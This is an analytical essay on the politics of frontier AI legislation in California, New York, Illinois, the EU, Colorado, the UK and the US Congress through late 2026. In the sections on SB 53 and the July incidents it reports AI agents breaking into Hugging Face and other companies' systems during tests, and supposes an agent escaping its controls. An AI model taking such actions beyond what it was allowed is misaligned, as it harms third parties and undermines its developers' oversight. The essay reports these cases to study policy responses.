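California had a frontier AI law less than 20 months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a short wait compared with train control or congestion charges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, then signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, a year later. Because the author and the governor were the same both times, it is easier than usual to work out why only the second bill became law.

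### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

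The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Meta, OpenAI and some leading Democrats in Congress opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, argued in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amendment could fix the bill's flaws and that regulation should be national.

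Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signalled in July 2024 that it could support the bill if it were amended. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and the threat of perjury charges from the bill, and the Los Angeles Times then counted Anthropic among its supporters. OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024), but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

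### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics, including the computer vision pioneer Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, to supply that analysis. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures. It also favoured whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

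Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, before the draft appeared. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the rules on safety disclosure in July, after the final report.

The bill's author then narrowed it to answer opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also limited the strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. The table compares the amended bill with SB 1047.

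| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Penalties for harm of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow the company's own framework |
| Testing | Mandatory risk assessment, outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | The company describes its tests and publishes summaries of the results, but the law sets no standard |
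| Transparency | A redacted safety plan for the public, with full access for the attorney general | A published safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees and some contractors | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |

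The main difference, shown in the first two rows, is that SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps to prevent severe harm and to pay if they failed, while SB 53 requires them to explain what steps they are taking and then follow them. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 still has some force because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks a promise it has published under the law. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law also produces information that legislators could use to write stricter rules later, which is useful because nobody can say how likely the worst harms are.

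SB 53 defines some reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. If an AI agent escaped its controls and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet that definition, although the developer might have to report it under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

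The legislature passed both bills, and early counts of the Assembly votes were similar, at 41 to 9 for SB 1047 and 45 to 7 for SB 53. Newsom's decision settled the outcome both times, so an explanation has to account for why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

The specific objections in Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 don't explain very well why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its revenue test concentrates the strictest duties on even fewer companies. Like SB 1047, it doesn't distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses. If those objections had been his main reasons for vetoing SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

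The working group's report better explains why Newsom signed SB 53. He had asked for evidence, and in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and said that SB 53 built on it. The bill's sponsors had prepared for this with a letter that matched its main provisions to four of the report's recommendations (reproduced in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). Newsom could therefore sign a frontier AI law without appearing to have reversed himself.

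But the report did not determine what the law contained. Bommasani and colleagues advised against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, because a small developer can produce a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. SB 53 has such a threshold anyway. They also stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener removed the audits. Business groups opposing the bill also quoted the report in their letter against it. The report's role was similar to that of the national security commissions Tama studied, which mostly lent credibility to existing ideas. SB 53's whistleblower protection and computing cluster, for example, had both been in SB 1047.

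Industry opposition was weaker in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September and credited the lessons of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). Several trade associations registered opposition to the bill, but OpenAI did not. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter sent to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf that August, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, according to PYMNTS. SB 53 was narrower, letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce moved from strong opposition in 2024 to "oppose unless amended", and thanked Wiener for his changes.

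These shifts seem to have followed the narrowing more than they caused it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last major amendments, and in its letter praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company had also given SB 1047 some support, but that bill was vetoed. Developers had less to oppose in 2025 because SB 53 mostly required what they had already promised to do voluntarily, a point Senator Scott Wiener's office used to promote the bill.

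SB 53's narrower scope is therefore probably the best explanation for the different outcome, and the expert report is the next best. The two are hard to separate because they came together, and a narrower bill might still have failed without a report for Newsom to cite. Wiener had also narrowed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed it. Those changes had kept liability for harm and the state's power to keep a model off the market. SB 53 left out both, and that seems to have been what mattered.

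No disaster prompted SB 53. Its sponsors credited their persistence, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described a campaign lasting several years. Persistence kept a bill available, but it can't explain why one became law in 2025 and not in 2024, since the campaigners were active in both years.

### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than the final SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

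New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on this condition in December 2025. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the text with provisions that closely follow California's, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul and Newsom could both threaten a veto, but Hochul could use the threat to rewrite the bill after it had passed.

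New York kept two provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the requirements could grow without another vote. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

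New York had no equivalent of California's working group, yet Governor Hochul also accepted a frontier AI law once it had become narrower. This suggests that SB 53 became law more because of its reduced scope than because of the working group. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Hochul borrowed from SB 53, which the working group's report had influenced.

California's example probably also weakened opposition. OpenAI (2025) had warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. After SB 53, New York could avoid adding to that patchwork, and add little to developers' costs, by using similar definitions. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, though they said they would prefer a national law. Carmakers had reasoned similarly about emissions limits in the 1960s.

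Hochul signed the act days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order did not deter her, and it may have made aligning New York with California more attractive to her.

### Audits return in Illinois and California

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Wiener had given up a similar requirement to get SB 53 passed.

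The law was almost certainly not a response to the incident in the same month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Illinois legislature normally ends its regular session on 31 May, so members would have voted before the attack. The audit requirement was proposed even earlier. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits.

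SB 315 fits Kingdon's account of the policy stream, in which a proposal can fail in one place and survive in another. It is also evidence against the idea that frontier AI laws pass only if they are weakened. Judging from the order of events, Illinois could copy most of an existing model and argue about one addition, whereas California had to settle everything at once. A close study of the Illinois negotiations might support a different explanation.

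SB 53, the RAISE Act and its amendments were all complete before July 2026, so the incidents cannot explain them either.

The incidents could have influenced SB 813 and AB 1405, which California added in September 2026, but members had already introduced both bills in February 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. Their basic designs therefore came from the policy stream.

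The timing is harder to explain, because California's two-year session was ending and bills that had not passed by 31 August 2026 would have lapsed. A similar deadline complicates the history of the 2008 rail law. But there is some evidence that the attack changed the politics. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents, and that OpenAI called for stronger rules on 21 August, ten days before the deadline. According to Forkast, OpenAI then endorsed further safety measures in California.

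An incident that pushes a leading opponent of regulation to ask for it could matter more than one that only alarms the public. But OpenAI had its own reasons to ask, since it was under pressure over its agents' conduct and stricter rules may burden its competitors more. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of compliance staff and monitoring technology could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned a year earlier against imposing large companies' burdens on small ones. The 1938 airline law had protected established companies in a similar way.

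The evidence suggests that an existing proposal and a closing policy window helped these two laws pass. The July attack and OpenAI's change of position probably helped too, but the bills might have passed without them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after an expert group spent two years on ethical guidelines and policy advice. The proposal regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices and imposed strict duties on high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because one model can write poems, screen applicants and explain chemistry.

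Negotiators had noticed the gap by 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and six days later the member states' governments adopted a common position that left the Commission to decide most details on general-purpose AI later. Within months ChatGPT had tens of millions of users, including members of the European Parliament. In June 2023 the Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version of the act that put specific duties on the developers of the underlying models.

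ChatGPT's release caused no sudden harm, so it was a focusing event only in Kingdon's broader sense. It had such a large effect because a suitable law was already halfway through the legislative process.

Resistance to binding rules for model developers came late, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against binding rules. American developers had also argued against strict treatment. The dispute threatened the whole AI Act, with European elections due the following June.

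Negotiators settled it in December by dividing models into two groups. All developers of general-purpose models have to provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025.

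The evidence for a policy window is strong here. Work done before November 2022 suggests the act would have covered general-purpose AI anyway, but probably less extensively and in vaguer terms. Reduced scope then helped secure agreement, since few European companies were near the threshold for the stricter duties.

Opposition to the rest of the law continued after it passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards companies would need to comply were also late, which gave the act's supporters a reason to accept some delay. An amending law, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

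The amending law did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models, so the rules added to the act at the last stage because of ChatGPT applied before most of the rules that the Commission had originally planned. The amending law also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI statute was the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, though it was not a frontier AI law. It gave companies that used AI for these decisions, and the developers who supplied them, a duty of care to prevent discrimination.

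Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 but publicly urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A task force studied possible changes, but the two sides could not agree on them. In an August 2025 special session, legislators postponed the start to the end of June 2026. Colorado then replaced the act in May 2026 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*), so the original statute never took effect.

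Colorado's AI law shows why a signature alone is a poor measure of success. It passed in 2024 while few businesses were paying attention, and opposition grew once companies worked out what it would require of them. Its duties also fell on thousands of employers, banks and landlords, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, some of which already did most of what it requires. A law with a wide scope may still pass, but more people then have a reason to try to undo it.

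The order of events suggests that the replacement happened mainly because the opposing coalition changed. The July 2026 incidents played no part, since they came two months after the replacement.

### The United Kingdom's missing bill

With few veto points, the United Kingdom should in theory have found legislation easier than any of these places.

In August 2023 the Commons science and technology committee urged the government to introduce an AI bill in the next parliamentary session. The government instead hosted an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test frontier models with their developers' cooperation.

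Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won a majority of more than 150 seats that July, and the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, indicated in late 2024 that legislation would follow within a year, but it did not. Newspaper reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. Ministers also hoped that AI companies would invest in Britain.

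In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI regulator, but it had little chance of passing without the government's support.

This failed case is a useful test of the window model. No leading minister was willing to spend time and political capital on the bill, even though the country had expert advice, a new government with a large majority and a manifesto promise, which together look like an open political window. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the politics stream was not ready. An observer could have checked this at the time by looking for a named bill and a minister publicly committed to passing it.

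The testing institute may also have reduced the pressure to legislate. Ministers could point to its work on frontier risks, and companies had a reason to keep cooperating if they thought doing so would prevent a law. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the fear of upsetting the US government.

On 7 September 2026 a government update on its AI plans listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

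## Frontier AI in the US Congress after the 2026 incidents

The US Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, although members had been proposing such laws for more than three years. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for a federal body that would license developers of the most advanced models, audit them and make them report harmful incidents. A House task force of 24 members under Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published a broad report on AI in December 2024. In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals. No committee had marked it up by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

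In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) complains that most earlier federal bills were inoffensive. A typical bill would have started a consultation on a voluntary incident-reporting scheme.

Congress had, however, voted on whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption tried again that December with the defence authorisation bill, but negotiators left it out despite President Trump's support, MeriTalk reported. The proposal had too many opponents in both parties to be included, even in a must-pass bill.

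On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which suggests it also saw the limits of an executive order.

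### The Great American AI Act

The politics began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock writes that officials who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security then began talking about balancing innovation and safety. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The review was voluntary, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as going further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

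Two days later Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The companies would also have had to report serious safety incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year.

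Some of the draft's transparency provisions copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock. Its main addition was a federal agency with power to write detailed rules. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit authority to set standards for them, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects these auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. Under the draft, the federal agency would have licensed auditors and written rules on conflicts of interest.

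On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew the models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lau and colleagues report that several legislators saw the episode as a chance to pass a law. Trahan complained that there had been "No law. No process. No oversight." The episode also gave companies a reason to want a statute, since meeting predictable duties may cost less than suddenly having to withdraw a product. Some airlines had reasoned similarly after the Civil Aeronautics Board began changing its rules without waiting for Congress.

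### Why preemption divides the bill's possible supporters

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan eventually did, in exchange for the audits and reporting. For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

A company that already follows SB 53 gains little from a federal law that adds another set of requirements, but it gains more if that law also stops the 50 state legislatures from adding their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mainly on his assumptions about adoption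 and productivity.

Some of the industry objected to what the bill required in exchange for preemption. NetChoice, another trade group, said the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Opponents objected that preemption would take away laws they had already won and the chance to pass stronger ones. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group advertised against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The leaders of two unions answered with a "hard no", and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband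 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The draft's vague wording made this opposition broader than it had to be. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock argues that courts would probably go further and ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating development. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots and children might be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models. People with no interest in frontier audits therefore had a reason to oppose the bill, which offered them nothing in return.

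Bullock thinks most AI safety groups would have supported the bill, or at least stayed neutral, if it had displaced state laws only on the subjects it covered. This is a plausible basis for a deal, but companies would gain less from it because they would still face state laws on training data, children and discrimination.

The sunset clause did not settle the dispute. States would have regained their powers automatically after three years, so companies would have needed another act of Congress to extend preemption. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Opponents expected the most important state laws to come within those three years.

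### The July incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its own agents, which had broken in during an internal test. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of the technology firm Modal. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. These dates come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

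The breach fits some parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than others.

| Condition | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes |
| Relatively rare | Yes, though Anthropic soon disclosed similar cases |
| Causes harm or suggests greater harm | Mainly suggests greater harm |
| Affects a particular place or community | Only weakly, since the known victims were technology companies |
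| Policymakers and the public learn at the same time | Mostly, but the developers learned of their own role first |

The most important difference from Chatsworth or the Exxon Valdez is probably that the incidents did not directly harm members of the public. There were no bereaved families to keep visiting congressional offices after reporters lost interest. Some people inside the industry partly took on that role. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said in a public letter that society might need the option to "buy time" to address new risks.

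Developers also have more control over how the public learns of an AI incident than a shipping company has over news of an oil spill. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Anthropic's cases became public when Anthropic disclosed them. Without a duty to report, a near miss may never become a focusing event, because only the company knows about it.

People also drew different lessons from the same breach, as they do from mass shootings. Lieu wanted a way to shut down dangerous systems. Nvidia and other companies that favour freely downloadable models argued for more open tools, pointing out that defenders had used such a model to help contain the breach.

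#### Three bills in three days

On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing models before release. Two more bills followed on 23 July: the FRONTIER Act, which revised the Obernolte and Trahan draft, and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. Congress seldom writes bills that quickly, so the breach may not have produced all three.

The FRONTIER Act came seven weeks after the June draft. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributes the revision to feedback during those weeks. The breach may have influenced the bill's final wording or date, but it can't explain the basic design, just as the Exxon Valdez spill can't explain an oil-spill bill that was already before Congress.

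Lieu's bill is more closely connected to the breach, since it concerns AI systems that their developers need to stop. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The main idea was not new, since California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024. The bill might not cover a case like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors may have settled most of the text before they knew what had happened.

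#### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as California's. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it places them in three tiers:

- All of them must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
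- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to check whether their precautions are adequate.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in a hearing and in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This provision looks like a response to the administration's improvised action against Anthropic in June, although the summary does not give that reason.

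The preemption clause became much narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. This is close to the exchange Bullock had suggested, and he called the revision "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, so its collection, which did not include CCIA, can't show how much support the bill had overall.

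### Four months without a floor vote

The sponsors divided the June draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

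According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a September markup and new language on containing AI systems in response to the breach. By 17 September Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", was instead hoping for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a single bill that combined the pieces. On 16 September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

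The House calendar and the approaching election probably explain part of this delay. Splitting the draft let several committees work at once, but the most contested part still depended on one committee that controlled its own schedule. The bill never reached a vote, so its opponents did not have to vote it down.

#### Company promises and a voluntary accord

Several companies called for regulation during these months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed in June that governments require third-party testing and have the power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI supported stronger rules in California in August, after the breach. Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. The two groups did not agree on preemption.

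On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

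The accord could help a later law, because companies that already pay for an external auditor have less to lose if Congress requires one. Earlier voluntary promises helped SB 53 in this way. The accord could also let politicians say that they have dealt with the problem, as British ministers could after they set up a testing institute. A law would still bind companies that might otherwise abandon their promises when a competitor gets ahead.

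### The midterm elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both put money into the elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Neither sum is proof that the money changed a result, because donors often back candidates who were already likely to win.

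Democrats won both chambers on 3 November from Republicans, who had held 53 Senate seats and a narrow House majority. CBS News reported the House result in *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026), and the Associated Press called the Senate that night, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). By 1 December Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

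In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could have said yes without having heard of the Hugging Face breach. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) names the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran as important issues in the campaign. The AI incidents are therefore unlikely to have caused the change of majority, although they may have made new members more interested in AI.

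#### Trahan reworks the bill

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development, for three years | New duties on developers in three areas | Only those weaker than the federal law |
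| Outside checks | Audits twice a year | Annual audits, plus continuing checks on the largest developers | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Incident reports | Required | Required, with large developers also reporting risks from internal use | Required for more kinds of incident |

Preempting only weaker state laws gives companies almost nothing, since a developer that meets the federal standard will usually satisfy a weaker state one and would still have to follow any stricter one. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports but less frequent audits than the federal law.

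The election is the best explanation for this change. The breach had happened four months earlier, and in September Obernolte was still planning a vote on a version both sponsors supported. Sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed dropping the provision that had brought Republicans and companies into the deal. In a Democratic House, she would no longer need Obernolte to get a hearing. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, had also said he would reject a federal ceiling.

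#### The defence bill and a different scandal

The annual defence authorisation bill was another route to passing a law before the end of the year. The House version, which passed 216 to 212 in July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with whistleblower protections. In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks, according to GovInfo, but submitted amendments are not guaranteed a vote.

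Such provisions suit the bill because the lawmakers who write it oversee the military. The previous year's act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, including one that created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI. None of these provisions would require OpenAI or Anthropic to undergo an audit.

In November a scandal about Nvidia and restricted chips reaching China took over much of the discussion. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip export controls to the final defence bill. By 1 December lawmakers were circulating several versions. The scandal involved a foreign rival and a well-known company, and lawmakers could respond with existing bills, so it competed with the July incidents for attention and for space in the must-pass defence bill.

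#### What the incidents changed and what the election changed

The order of events allows a rough separation of causes.

| Development | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reporting in a serious federal draft | June | Mythos and the earlier state laws |
| Narrower preemption | June to July | Objections to the draft |
| Pressure for containment rules and an early vote | August to September | The July incidents |
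| Preemption of weaker state laws only | November | The election |
| Chip controls in the defence bill | November | The Nvidia scandal |

On this reading, the incidents made existing proposals more urgent but did not bring any of them to a floor vote, while the election changed who could decide a bill's contents. The two causes are hard to separate fully because one can work through the other. For example, Democratic and Republican House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and it plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress. The July incidents may have inspired that plan, and the election may have made it easier to recruit members.

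### The debate over warning shots

In AI debates, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not catastrophic itself. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after one. They often cite the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. He added that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

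The record since July supports Friedman's claim that the response to a crisis depends on the ideas already available. Each of the July bills used existing concepts, and the most detailed one borrowed text from state laws. His claim that only a crisis brings change is weaker, because California and New York passed their laws without one. Mythos or even ChatGPT could be counted as a perceived crisis, but such a loose definition would make the claim impossible to test.

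#### The case for preparing

If attention lasts for months and a good bill takes longer to write, reformers have to start before the incident. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for example, had negotiated for months before June and then spent seven weeks revising the draft in public. If they had started on 21 July, they would probably have had nothing comparable ready before the House left for the election.

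Preparation can also improve the response. In June, the administration had no suitable law for dealing with a dangerous model, so it used export controls, which forced Anthropic to cut off American customers too. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the expertise to regulate frontier AI in days or even months. He thinks a law is worth passing even if officials enforce it poorly at first, because the legal powers would already be in place when a later government wanted to use them.

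The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft bills and the 1962 drug law also suggest that preparation helps, but both are cases in which it succeeded. Many other proposals were also ready and failed, and a prepared text has little effect on senators who oppose its purpose.

#### Incidents that people ignore

Those who doubt the value of warning shots can point out that Congress had not held a floor vote on any of the main frontier bills by early December, more than four months after the breach. Most of the rail accidents that train control could have prevented led to no mandate either. Another common example is research that makes viruses more dangerous, which Congress did not broadly ban even after the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and drew attention to a possible laboratory leak. Trump restricted federal funding for such research by executive order in May 2025, more than five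 years after the outbreak began.

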